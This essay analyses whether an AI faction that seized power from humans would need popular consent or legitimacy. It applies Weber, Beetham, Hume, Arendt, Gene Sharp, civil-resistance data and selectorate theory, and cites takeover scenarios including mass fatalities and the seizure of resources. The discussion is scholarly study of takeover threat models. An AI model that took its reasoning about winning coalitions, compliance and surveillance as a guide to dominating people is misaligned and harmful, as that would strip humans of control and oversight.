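# Popular consent and legitimacy as resources a would-be AI ruler must win

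## What consent, compliance and legitimacy mean, and the argument at stake

Legitimacy is the right to rule, or the belief among the ruled that a ruler has that right. Consent is their agreement to be ruled. Philosophers have mostly treated the two as conditions that make government morally acceptable. Historians and political scientists also treat them as resources. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to obey them, and conquerors have often courted the people they defeated because willing subjects were easier to govern than hostile ones.

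Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now apply these ideas to AI systems, which some of them think might one day seize power from humans. They ask what an AI faction, meaning one or more AI systems that pursue power together and are under no human's control, would need from the people it ruled. The more it needed, the more leverage people would keep after losing control of the machines, and if it needed nothing, they would have none.

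### What an AI takeover is

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He sets aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power, and cases where AI makes the world so complex that people gradually lose control of it without any system seizing power.

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not do. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to feed and house themselves and build a decent life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. These can occur separately. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.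 Humans have then lost their say in the larger course of events, but no machine gives them orders. A faction that took over in this way would not rule anybody and would have no use for consent. Consent becomes relevant when a takeover includes domination, because the faction then issues commands and wants people to carry them out.

None of the three forms requires anyone to die. Neither does the catastrophe described in Joseph Carlsmith's widely cited *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which is the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. A faction might also have practical reasons to keep people alive, at least at first. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone in a society like the present one would probably doom itself. Such a system runs on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its processors last about five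 to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Bales adds that a system might want to control living people because their labour could serve its goals, and because people left free might shut it down or build a rival to it.

The second motive could also lead an AI to kill people, since killing them stops them from interfering. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that AI systems that took over might care a little about human survival, or expect some other power to reward them for it, but that a strategy that kills large numbers of people might also work better. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Redwood about the likely death toll, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction because humans would fight back. Both writers more or less admit that they are guessing, but their arguments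 leave rule over a large living population as one possible outcome among several.

### Five words for going along with a ruler

Suppose a foreign army occupies a country, and a clerk in a provincial tax office has to decide what to do on Monday morning.

If she stays at home and keeps quiet, she *acquiesces*, which means she neither resists nor actively helps. If she goes back to her desk and works through the new assessments, she *complies*, which means she does what the ruler orders for whatever reason, such as her salary, fear of arrest or twenty years of habit. *Collaboration* is active service to an outside ruler by a member of the ruled society. She collaborates if she volunteers the names of households that hid income from the old government, or offers to train the occupier's own men. The line between compliance and collaboration is blurred, since a competent clerk who only follows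 orders may be more useful to an army than an incompetent informer.

*Perceived legitimacy* is the belief that a ruler has the right to be obeyed. The occupier benefits when many clerks believe this about him. *Consent* requires still more. The clerk consents if she agrees to be ruled and could have refused without soldiers coming to her door.

The order runs roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger form does not always include the weaker ones. The clerk may think the occupier's rule entirely rightful and still be lazy, or she may sell him information while despising him. He cannot easily tell the cases apart, because the entries in the ledger look the same. The differences appear under strain, for example when wages arrive late or when a rumour spreads that the army is about to leave.

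A ruler can also get people to go along through coercion, which means threatening them, or manipulation, which means deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Neither produces consent in the sense just given, though both can produce a signature or a vote.

### Weber's belief and Beetham's objection

Most social science on the subject starts from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power broadly, as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He wanted a narrower concept for the study of government, which he called *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control") and defined as the probability that a given group will obey a command with a given content. He thought that every true case of it involves a minimum of voluntary submission, meaning that people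 have some interest in obeying. A clerk who works for her wages meets this condition, even though she may not have consented to anything.

Controlling many people normally takes a staff, Weber went on, and a ruler therefore has to keep the staff loyal. Custom, affection, pay and ideals all help. Pay alone makes for an unstable bond, in his view, and even the whole set is not reliable enough. Normally there is a further element, the belief in legitimacy, and he observed that every system of authority tries to cultivate it. He sorted legitimate authority into three pure types by the ground of the belief:

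- **Traditional.** People believe in the sanctity of long-standing custom. They obey the person who holds the customary position, and custom binds him too.
- **Charismatic.** People follow a leader because they believe that he has exceptional gifts. He has to keep proving them. Weber's example of failure is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after droughts and floods and might even have to abdicate.
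- **Legal-rational.** People obey an impersonal order of rules. They obey an official only because the rules gave him his office, and only within its limits.

Weber expected historical cases to mix these types. A conqueror might draw on one of them. If he keeps the finance ministry in place and issues his decrees through it in the usual form, the tax clerk may go on obeying the ministry and hardly notice that she now serves him.

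David Beetham, a British political theorist, thought Weber's influence here an almost complete disaster. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) objected that if legitimacy were simply the belief in legitimacy, a ruler could produce it with good publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. He argued instead that power is legitimate when one can justify it by the beliefs that people in that society hold, whether or not they have yet drawn the conclusion. For example, he argued that the British voting system was losing legitimacy because its results had diverged from the votes cast, in a country that believed in representation. This weakness could develop without any change in people's beliefs, and it existed before anyone exploited it.

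Beetham also thought that legitimacy includes things that are not beliefs at all. He distinguished three levels, each with its own way of failing:

| Level | What makes power legitimate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The ruler acquired and uses power according to established rules | Illegitimacy, as after a coup |
| Shared beliefs | Rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit |
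| Expressed consent | Subordinates act in ways that their society counts as consent, such as an oath, a contract or a vote | Delegitimation, when people withdraw consent |

On the simple belief view, a sufficiently persuasive AI system could become legitimate through persuasion alone. On Beetham's view, it would also have to gain power under rules that people already accept and obtain public acts of consent. That would be harder but not impossible, because a system that could change people's shared beliefs could meet some of these requirements by doing so.

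Beetham's argument against Weber explains well why regimes lose support. But he goes too far when he says that once we have the public evidence, we no longer need to ask what people believe. Whether a clerk keeps working under an occupier depends partly on what she thinks of him, and she may believe he is more or less legitimate than he is. It is therefore useful to keep the term "perceived legitimacy" for the belief, and to use Beetham's three levels to explain why the belief lasts or decays.

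Beetham also uses "consent" more loosely than the definition above. He counts an oath of allegiance even if a person swears it purely out of self-interest, because it creates an obligation and shows third parties that the ruler has support. He doesn't require a choice between alternatives. He does treat consent under manifest duress as a defect. But a clerk who swears the oath because the job depends on it falls somewhere in between, and it is a matter of degree how large a penalty must be before refusal is no longer a real option.

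### Having the right and seeming to have it

Weber and Beetham were explaining how people behave. Moral philosophers have usually asked about *normative legitimacy*, which is whether a ruler has the right to rule, whatever the subjects think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main theories. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. David Hume replied that states have almost always begun in violence. Immanuel Kant accepted Hume's point about history and used the social contract as a test of laws, which pass if everyone could have consented to them. John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, holds that only actual consent makes a particular state legitimate, however good the moral case for having a state.

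A ruler could have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy, most obviously by lying. On some theories, the reverse is also possible. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. By that standard alone, a very competent AI administrator might be justified even if nobody had accepted it. Simmons would deny that such an administrator had any right to rule. The dispute has little immediate effect on an AI faction that needs tax clerks, however, because a right to rule doesn't motivate clerks who don't recognise it.

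### The argument in four premises

The claim that an AI faction could not rule without people's agreement rests on an argument of this form:

1. Ruling consists of acts that other people perform. They collect the taxes, guard the prisons and repair the power lines.
2. A ruler cannot get some of those acts by force at a bearable cost.
3. The people who perform them can withhold them together.
4. An AI faction would need those acts from humans.

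Therefore the faction must win broad consent.

The first premise has a long history. Étienne de La Boétie in the sixteenth century and Hume in the eighteenth both held that the few rule the many only because the many go along. Weber was more careful, writing that control of many people "normally (not always)" requires a staff. The premise looks solid as a description of past governments, but it applies less clearly to a future in which soldiers and clerks are machines, which is why an automated coup would be such a break with the past.

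There is good reason to accept some version of the second premise. Beetham points out that a ruler without legitimacy can survive on incentives and sanctions, but has to spend heavily on coercion and gets poor work from unwilling people. Such a ruler also has only force to fall back on. Once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer intervene, the governments of Eastern Europe had nothing else to keep them in power. Bales similarly argues that a self-interested AI system might do better to trade than to use force, because force invites retaliation. Humans would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and they might find allies among rival systems.

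But trade is different from consent. If force fails, the faction can try wages, and people who take them comply without agreeing to be ruled. Wages also face what political scientists call a commitment problem: a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Workers helping to build their replacements would have reason to doubt that the pay would continue.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. If only one clerk stays at home, she loses her job and changes nothing. She might well stay at home if she expected the whole office to do the same, but her colleagues are waiting to see what she does. Weber allowed that some people submit because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative. People in that position may share a grievance and still be unable to act on it together.

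The fourth premise is the weakest. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of AI capability. Below it, AI systems are too weak to gain power over humans. Above it, they do every task better than people can and have little to fear from them, so they don't need human labour and have little reason to control it. Only within the zone could a faction dominate humans and still have a use for them. If capabilities grow fairly continuously, AI systems should pass through the zone, but the passage might be short. The zone might also be empty, because any system strong enough to overpower humanity might already be strong enough to do without it. The facts that AI Impacts cites about power plants and chip supply chains show that AI systems depend on people in the present economy, but not how long that will last.

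A faction that stopped depending on people would not necessarily leave them in peace. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which humans have enough leverage only while the AI's dependence on them and its losses from a conflict together exceed the share of resources that humans need. In response to the objection that an AI with no need of humans could simply ignore them, the paper argues that the danger remains as long as the AI wants the resources they hold. Bales similarly argues, without a formal model, that a system with sufficiently unlimited goals might take what people live on without ever giving them an order. So if the fourth premise is false, people lose their bargaining power and may still be in conflict with the AI over resources.

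The conclusion also would not follow even if all four premises were true. The first difficulty is the word "broad". Weber described rulers who can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the population, because their guards share their interests and their subjects are helpless. These rulers still have to keep the support of their guards. Beetham wrote that power needs to bind in "at least the most significant" of the subordinates. Political scientists call the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power the *winning coalition*, and it can be a tiny part of the population. On these premises, a faction that depended on ten thousand engineers would not have to win over anyone else.

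The second difficulty is the word "consent." The premises concern acts, and people perform the same acts out of belief, for money, from habit or because someone has deceived them. The tax clerk who despises the occupier and works for her salary could satisfy all four premises without consenting to his rule. The premises support at most the weaker conclusion that an AI faction would have to secure dependable compliance from the people whose work it could not replace.

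## The claim that all power rests on cooperation

The premise that ruling consists of acts other people perform can mean simply that every ruler needs some people to carry out his orders. It can also mean, more ambitiously, that the people he rules hold his power and could take it back by refusing to obey. Only the ambitious claim would give a whole population leverage over a ruler, human or artificial. The writers who made the idea famous tend to give reasons for the modest claim and then assert the ambitious one, although each also made remarks that show the first does not establish the second.

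### La Boétie's tyrant and his helpers

Étienne de La Boétie was a law student when he wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1550 (English translation by Harry Kurz, 1942). He wanted to know why a million people would serve one man who has "no other power than the power they give him". He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anybody else, and depends on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. If people stopped supplying him, he would fall without anyone attacking him, like a huge statue that has lost its pedestal.

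La Boétie thought cowardice could explain why two or ten people obey one man, but not why a million do. He mainly blamed custom. The first generation submits to force, and its children obey without regret because they have known nothing else. He made an exception for conquest. A nation that has lost a war and has to serve the winning faction, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants, obeys because it is weaker, and he did not find that puzzling.

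The last part of the *Discourse* gives a different explanation, which La Boétie called the secret of domination. The tyrant controls some subjects by means of others, much as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood. Five or six favourites have his ear. Six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred find posts in the provinces and the treasury for six thousand more. Further down, a hundred thousand people or even millions receive favours they would lose if he fell. La Boétie thought that almost as many people might gain from a tyranny as would prefer liberty.

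This pyramid makes the advice to stop serving much harder to follow. A peasant who holds back his grain faces a salaried tax collector with armed men, and the collector would lose his living if he joined the peasant. People near the top can bring the tyrant down, and La Boétie observed that most earlier tyrants were killed by their closest favourites. The peasant doesn't have that access to the tyrant.

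### Hume on opinion and the guards

Nearly two centuries later, Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, was also surprised by how easily the few govern the many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, presumably because they outnumber their governors, who therefore have only opinion to support them. He distinguished two kinds of opinion. Opinion of interest is the sense that government is useful and that the present one is as good as any other people could easily set up. Opinion of right is the belief that certain people are entitled to power, or to their property.

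Hume answered the objection that people often obey out of fear by arguing that fear itself depends on opinion. A tyrant can physically hurt only the few people within his reach and needs others to act for him beyond that, so anyone who fears him must already believe that those others will obey. This is a good reply, but it establishes less than it seems to, because Hume allowed that the opinion may be only what people presume others think. A regime could survive because each subject expected the rest to obey, even if none of them thought it useful or rightful.

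Hume's examples narrow the claim further. He wrote that the sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like brute beasts, but had to lead his mamelukes (slave soldiers) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". He also wrote that a belief in the government's usefulness makes it secure when that belief prevails among people in general, "or among those who have the force in their hands". The "or" implies that a ruler can be secure with the support of his guards alone.

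### Arendt on power and violence

Hume's statement that force favours the governed looks odd now that governments have tanks. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) reached a similar conclusion without relying on that premise. She used "power" to mean the human ability to act together. This power belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. Violence relies on implements, and up to a point it can do without numbers, since one machine gunner can hold off hundreds of well-organised people.

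Arendt accepted that governments have always outgunned their subjects, by so much that better weapons make little difference. Revolutions still succeed, because this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey orders. When they stop, the weapons may change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. Her other example was Charles de Gaulle, who left Paris during the unrest of 1968 to ask his generals in Germany for support and made concessions to get it. She remarked that he would not have had to go if commands had been enough.

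Some of Arendt's argument is true by definition. If power means acting together, pointing a gun at people cannot create it, whatever they then do. She granted that a gun secures "the most instant and perfect obedience", and a ruler who only wants the grain delivered may be content with that. Her substantive claim is that no government in history has rested on violence alone. She held that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, though these helpers may be few.

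Slavery, the most despotic form of rule she knew, supports only the modest reading of the premise. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, and in her account the masters kept control more through organised solidarity with one another than through superior weapons. So slavery rested on cooperation among the slaveholders. They depended on the slaves' labour but didn't need their support, and for long periods that labour gave the slaves very little leverage.

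Hannah Arendt thought foreign occupation came closest to pure violence. An invader usually tries at once to set up a government of collaborators, because ruling without native support is difficult, though she thought it possible. She believed that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of Britain, the outcome would have been "massacre and submission". Violence can destroy a people's ability to act together, and terror then works by isolating them, since any neighbour may be an informer.

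This harms the victor as well. Arendt suggested that Soviet officials moved away from Stalin's methods because they realised that more terror would paralyse the whole country. This plausibly explains why rulers prefer cooperation, but it doesn't show that they need it, since a ruler willing to tolerate a half-paralysed country could still rule it for twenty years.

### Sharp's argument, step by step

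The American scholar Gene Sharp built these ideas into a theory that people could use. His *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* appeared in 1973 and ran to 902 pages. Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, gives the argument in brief, together with a list of 198 methods, among them petitions, boycotts and strikes. Activists took up his work enthusiastically, while few academics paid it much attention and policy-makers largely ignored it, according to Martin (2013), in *The Politics of Gene Sharp*. The reasoning has five steps:

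1. Rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from sources in society.
2. Those sources depend on the obedience and cooperation of subjects.
3. Obedience is essentially voluntary, even under threat.
4. Subjects can therefore withdraw it.
5. If enough of them withdraw it for long enough, the ruler has no power left.

Sharp lists six sources for the opening step:

| Source | What it consists of |
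|---|---|
| Authority | People's voluntary acceptance that the ruler may command them |
| Human resources | The number of people who obey or help, their share of the population and how they organise |
| Skills and knowledge | What those people can do, and how well it fits the ruler's needs |
| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, and a shared faith, ideology or sense of mission |
| Material resources | Control of property, money, natural resources, transport and communications |
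| Sanctions | The punishments available against subjects and against other rulers |

Sanctions look like the hardest case for the claim that a ruler's sources of power depend on his subjects, and Sharp handles it well. He argues that a ruler can punish people only if at least some subjects obey him, since somebody has to make the arrests. General obedience also makes punishment easier, because offenders are easier to spot when there are few of them. The same applies within organisations, where the level above can do very little if a whole department or branch office refuses an order.

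Koen Koch, a Dutch critic of Sharp, objected in 1984 that so many sources of power accumulate in the state that a withdrawal of popular support would barely affect them. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, replied that Koch had misread the theory, because Sharp counts officials, police and soldiers among the subjects whose consent a ruler needs. This is a fair reading of Sharp, but it does not show that shopkeepers and farmers outside the state have the same hold over a ruler as his own staff. Sharp himself writes that all rulers use the cooperation of part of society to rule the whole, and that people control a ruler most where he depends on them most. On Sharp's account, then, a ruler may depend on people other than those he oppresses.

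Defenders of nonviolent action reply that people whom the ruler does not need may still influence others who are a little closer to him. Those others influence people closer still, until the pressure reaches somebody whose work he cannot do without. For example, a farmer with no influence over a general may have a cousin who is a sergeant. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. Sharp describes a related process, "political jiu-jitsu", in which a ruler who uses violence against people who remain peaceful loses some of his own support.

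Such a chain surely exists in many countries, but it works only if every link holds. The sergeant must care what happens to his cousin, and the general must need the sergeant. A ruler can weaken the chain by recruiting guards from another region or religion, or by paying them so well that they stop listening to their relatives. La Boétie's pyramid is the same chain seen from the ruler's position, with favours passed down to stop complaints from coming up. An AI faction with no human intermediaries between itself and the population would have no such chain.

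Sharp argues that obedience is voluntary, even under threat. In his example, if a ruler shoots the men who refuse to dig a ditch, the ditch is still undug. Similarly, a man obeys if he walks to jail, but not if guards drag him there. Physical force can directly achieve only a few things, such as moving or restraining people and seizing their money or property. For nearly everything else, Sharp argues, the ruler must give people a reason to obey, and a threat works only if they fear it.

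This is right as an account of how threats work, but Sharp calls the result consent. He counts "intimidated consent" alongside free consent and concludes that all government is based on consent. In the stricter sense, a man who digs because he saw his neighbour shot has complied but not consented. Sharp's conclusion mostly amounts to the fact that people control their own movements, although it sounds like a discovery about the moral basis of government.

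The example also ignores the other people who could be made to dig. Shooting one man for refusing may be a very effective way to get the witnesses to dig, and Sharp concedes that most people in most situations will not accept the penalties for disobedience. One man's refusal leaves the ditch undug only as long as the ruler cannot find another person, or a machine, to dig it.

His short list of what force can do directly deserves more attention than he gives it, because it includes seizing property. A ruler who wants people's labour has to influence their will, but one who wants only their land can drive them off it if his soldiers are willing, and strikes by the people he evicts will not hurt him.

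Martin's main objection is to the claim that subjects can withdraw their obedience. Sharp divides society into a ruler and his subjects and explains obedience largely by psychological factors such as habit, fear, self-interest and lack of confidence. Martin thinks this leaves out social structure, by which he means patterns of interaction so regular that they acquire a momentum of their own. For instance, all the workers in a factory could in principle walk out and set up production elsewhere, but the owner of the new site would call the police and the old company would hire other workers.

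Martin adds that workers differ in pay, skill, sex and ethnicity, and that a regime can use these divisions. It may have won some workers over with favours or compromised them by involving them in repressing minorities. Many also benefit from a system that exploits them. Bureaucracy and the relation between men and women also fit Sharp's theory badly. Almost everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. McGuinness (1993), in an article also titled *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, argued that men's power over women does not rest on consent in several significant ways, which would leave women with no consent to withdraw.

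Technology also affects how well people can resist. Martin points out that a community able to feed and house itself can hold out longer against an aggressor. Telephones help resisters more than television does because they let people talk to each other rather than only receive messages. Martin admits that such facts fit into Sharp's list of sources of power, under material resources or skills. But he objects that they enter only as an afterthought, so the theory gives little help in predicting when a refusal will spread.

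Sharp's best defence is his own emphasis on independent organisations. He writes that isolated acts of disobedience may pass almost unnoticed, but that defiance by churches, trade unions, villages or the civil service can be decisive. Where such bodies are weak, so are the controls on the ruler. This makes the theory more realistic, but also conditional on subjects having organisations through which to withdraw their obedience. A sensible ruler will try to break up those organisations or take them over. Martin notes that many trade unions began in workers' struggles but later helped to stop unofficial strikes.

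Even so, Martin preferred Sharp's theory to its rivals as a tool for activists. He thought structural theories explain a great deal about why societies stay as they are but offer almost no guidance on how to change them. Experienced organisers usually know the local structure anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a guide for planning campaigns, but it doesn't support the general claim that subjects can always bring a ruler down.

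In Sharp's account, the effect of a refusal grows with the number of people who disobey and with how much the ruler depends on them. If the two multiply, which is the natural reading, the effect is small when either is very small. A million people whom the ruler does not need may achieve less than a few hundred who run the power stations.

A successful withdrawal of cooperation can also leave the means of rule intact for the next ruler. Martin's example is Iran, where a mostly nonviolent mass movement, organised partly through the bazaars, overthrew the Shah in 1978–79. The new rulers inherited his bureaucracy and armed forces, and centralised repression soon returned. Iranians brought down the Shah by withdrawing their cooperation, but this didn't give them control over his successor.

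### Evidence from resistance campaigns

Sharp mostly argued from historical examples, which a critic could always answer with other examples. To address this weakness, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Each campaign had at least a thousand participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede from a state. They classed each one as violent or nonviolent by its main method, and counted it as a success only if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and contributed visibly to the outcome.

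About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded by this measure, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan explained the difference chiefly by participation. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large and varied crowd is likely to include friends and relatives of officials and soldiers. They found that campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected, as one would expect from Galtung's chain. The causal direction is uncertain, because soldiers also abandon governments they already expect to lose. If the soldiers' choice matters so much, the result supports Hume's remark about the guards at least as well as Sharp's claim about the people.

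The data are also open to doubt. Governments may have crushed some small nonviolent movements before they reached a thousand participants or drew historians' attention, so failures are probably missing. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government already looks weak, although Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this. Sorting campaigns into only two classes hides the riots and street fighting that occurred in many they called nonviolent. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that omitted cases and unarmed violence of this kind had made strict nonviolence look more effective than it was. These criticisms weaken the comparison between the two methods more than they weaken the simpler finding that unarmed crowds have brought down many governments that outgunned them.

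Chenoweth later found in the same data that no campaign had failed when at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at its peak. This became known as the 3.5 per cent rule. It describes past cases, few of which reached that level, and most successful campaigns had lower participation. In 2020 Chenoweth acknowledged two exceptions in a longer list of campaigns, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–14. Both rulers had help from abroad. British troops put down the revolt in Brunei, and a Saudi-led force entered Bahrain to support its king. Two cases cannot prove much, but these are consistent with the idea that a crowd's strength depends on whether the ruler's soldiers come from the same society.

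The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen, from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent after 2010, according to Chenoweth's 2020 figures. The rate for violent campaigns after 2010 was only about 8 per cent. Chenoweth suggested that recent nonviolent movements were smaller at their peak and relied too heavily on demonstrations, and that governments had learned to handle them. Sharp's theory would explain the weakness of demonstrations, because a march shows a ruler how many people object to him, while a general strike also takes away work he needs. If rulers can adapt this much within two decades, past success rates are a poor guide to how a more capable ruler would fare.

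### Whose cooperation a ruler needs

Every ruler in these examples needed some people's help to rule, but it doesn't follow that he needed the help of the people he ruled. The slaveholders needed one another, and the sultan needed his mamelukes. In Brunei and Bahrain the decisive help came from another country. Such helpers may share the population's grievances, in which case the population can put pressure on the ruler through them. But they may just as easily live off the population's labour and want the arrangement to continue. Political scientists developed selectorate theory to explain why regimes differ in how many helpers a ruler needs and what he must give them.

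Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could end rulers' dependence on cooperation altogether, because they would remove the human factor and let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

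## Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory describes every government, whether a monarchy, a junta or a democracy, by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* (S) is everyone with an institutional say in who rules. The *winning coalition* (W) is the smallest part of the selectorate that can keep a ruler in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how many voters make a winning coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the coalition perhaps a few hundred of them. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) uses the theory to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others survive corruption, war and misery.

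### What supporters cost

A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the people he chooses. He can also provide public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everybody. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, illustrate the choice with a ruler who has $1,000 to spend. He can buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country, or divide the money among his supporters. Ten supporters would get $100 each and prefer the cash, while a hundred would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. With fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. A ruler who comes to depend on more people therefore has a reason to govern better, even if his character stays the same.

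The size of the selectorate affects how loyal coalition members are to the ruler. Suppose a rival offers a member more than the ruler pays her. The ruler has already filled his coalition with the people who like him best, but nobody knows yet who will get on with the rival. Once in office, the rival will keep the W people who suit him. In the model, her chance of being among them is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. The rival therefore can't credibly promise to keep her in his coalition after he wins.

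In a selectorate of 100,000, a defector has a 1 per cent chance of a place in the next coalition if the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, and a 50 per cent chance if he needs 50,000. To see how this affects the ruler's costs, suppose he has revenue of $100 million a year and pays only private rewards, and that supporters value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A rival can promise his backers the whole revenue in his first year, but after that he will pay no more than the present ruler does.

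| | W = 1,000 | W = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's chance of a place in the next coalition | 1% | 50% |
| The rival's best offer to each backer, paid once | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| What the ruler must pay each supporter every year | about $10,100 | about $364 |
| The ruler's total bill per year | about $10.1 million | about $18.2 million |

In the small coalition, a supporter turns down $100,000 because she would give up $10,100 a year with almost no chance of getting it back. The small coalition costs the ruler less in total, although each member lives far better. If the rival could guarantee defectors their places, the ruler would have to spend all $100 million to match him.

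In this simplified case, the ruler must spend R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S), where R is revenue and δ is the present value of a dollar next year. The formula applies as long as the coalition (W) is no more than about half the selectorate (S). The published model also includes public goods and diminishing returns, but there too the required spending rises with W and falls with S.

Rulers should therefore prefer small coalitions and large selectorates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify this combination with autocracies that have universal suffrage and rigged elections. The vote gives ordinary people almost no influence, but it shows insiders how many people could replace them. Insiders in a very small coalition want to keep newcomers out, since each one dilutes their share. Once the coalition passes a certain size, they would rather let more people in, because they then have less to fear from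 defecting and can make the ruler spend more on them.

### Tests of the theory

The 2003 book compared governments around the world and reported that larger coalitions were associated with higher growth, more civil liberties and better public health. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious statistical error in it. The book's measure of coalition size (W) correlated with democracy at about 0.8, and its method attributed all their shared variation to coalition size, which had the same effect as not controlling for democracy. After correction, 28 of the 70 estimates they checked lost statistical significance, and another five were significant with the opposite sign. The book had linked the largest coalitions to nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, an overestimate by a factor of more than four.

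Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests. They controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size (W), and W had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Part of the dispute is about what to hold constant. If needing many supporters is a large part of what makes a country democratic, then controlling for democracy as a whole removes some of the effect being measured. But if free courts and newspapers produce the effect, researchers may be wrongly attributing it to coalition size.

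The original measures were also crude, since W could take only five values and S only three. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a finer measure from the V-Dem project, which collects expert assessments of political institutions. The new measure generally predicted 30 measures of government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type did, even among autocracies alone. The political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson raise a problem that better data may not solve. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* they question whether the two concepts are useful where no formal institutions govern succession. If no rules settle who has a say in choosing the next dictator, those people are hard to count. The same problem would presumably arise if an AI faction seized power.

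The evidence supports the claim about public goods fairly well, but it gives less support to the idea that a narrow base is safe. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reviews research on regimes from 1789 to 2020 which found that those with larger support coalitions lasted longer. Diverse coalitions also helped regimes survive. With coalition size held constant, an otherwise average regime that relied on a single social group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 per cent for one supported by ten or more groups.

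This doesn't refute selectorate theory, which concerns leaders rather than regimes. A leader may stay in power for decades and leave behind a regime that collapses when he dies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that autocrats last about twice as long in office as democratic leaders on average. The research also counts a broader set of people, including any group whose desertion would substantially endanger the regime. But a faction that meant to rule for a very long time would care whether its regime survived, as well as its leader.

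### Threats from allies and from the masses

In that research, larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings but not of military coups. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, distinguishes the problem of controlling the masses from that of sharing power with the elites who help a dictator rule. By his count, 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them (68 per cent), popular uprisings removed 32 (11 per cent), and public pressure to democratise forced out another 30.

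These figures fit Hume's remark that a ruler has to win over his guards, though they probably understate the influence of crowds, since cases where generals depose a dictator to calm protests still count as coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have accounted for a smaller share of dictators' exits since the Cold War, partly because there are fewer military regimes. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* reports that a quarter of the autocrats who left office in 2010–2012 did so amid mass revolt, and that protests usually bring down a regime only if the army permits it.

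A ruler who guards against revolt may make a coup more likely, and vice versa. Smith (2023) predicts that leaders will widen the coalition when they mainly fear revolt and shrink it when they mainly fear a coup. A leader who fears revolt can also offer the public more, or take away the freedoms that people use to organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that this choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from. A ruler who relies on taxes needs people to keep working and trading, so closing newspapers and banning meetings may cost him more revenue than it would cost a ruler who relies on oil.

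Better surveillance also makes repression cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) draws on earlier research to argue that better surveillance lets an authoritarian government spend less on the public for the same reduction in the risk of revolt. The public could therefore lose some of its influence over a ruler long before he had machines that could replace his allies.

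### A ruler with no human supporters

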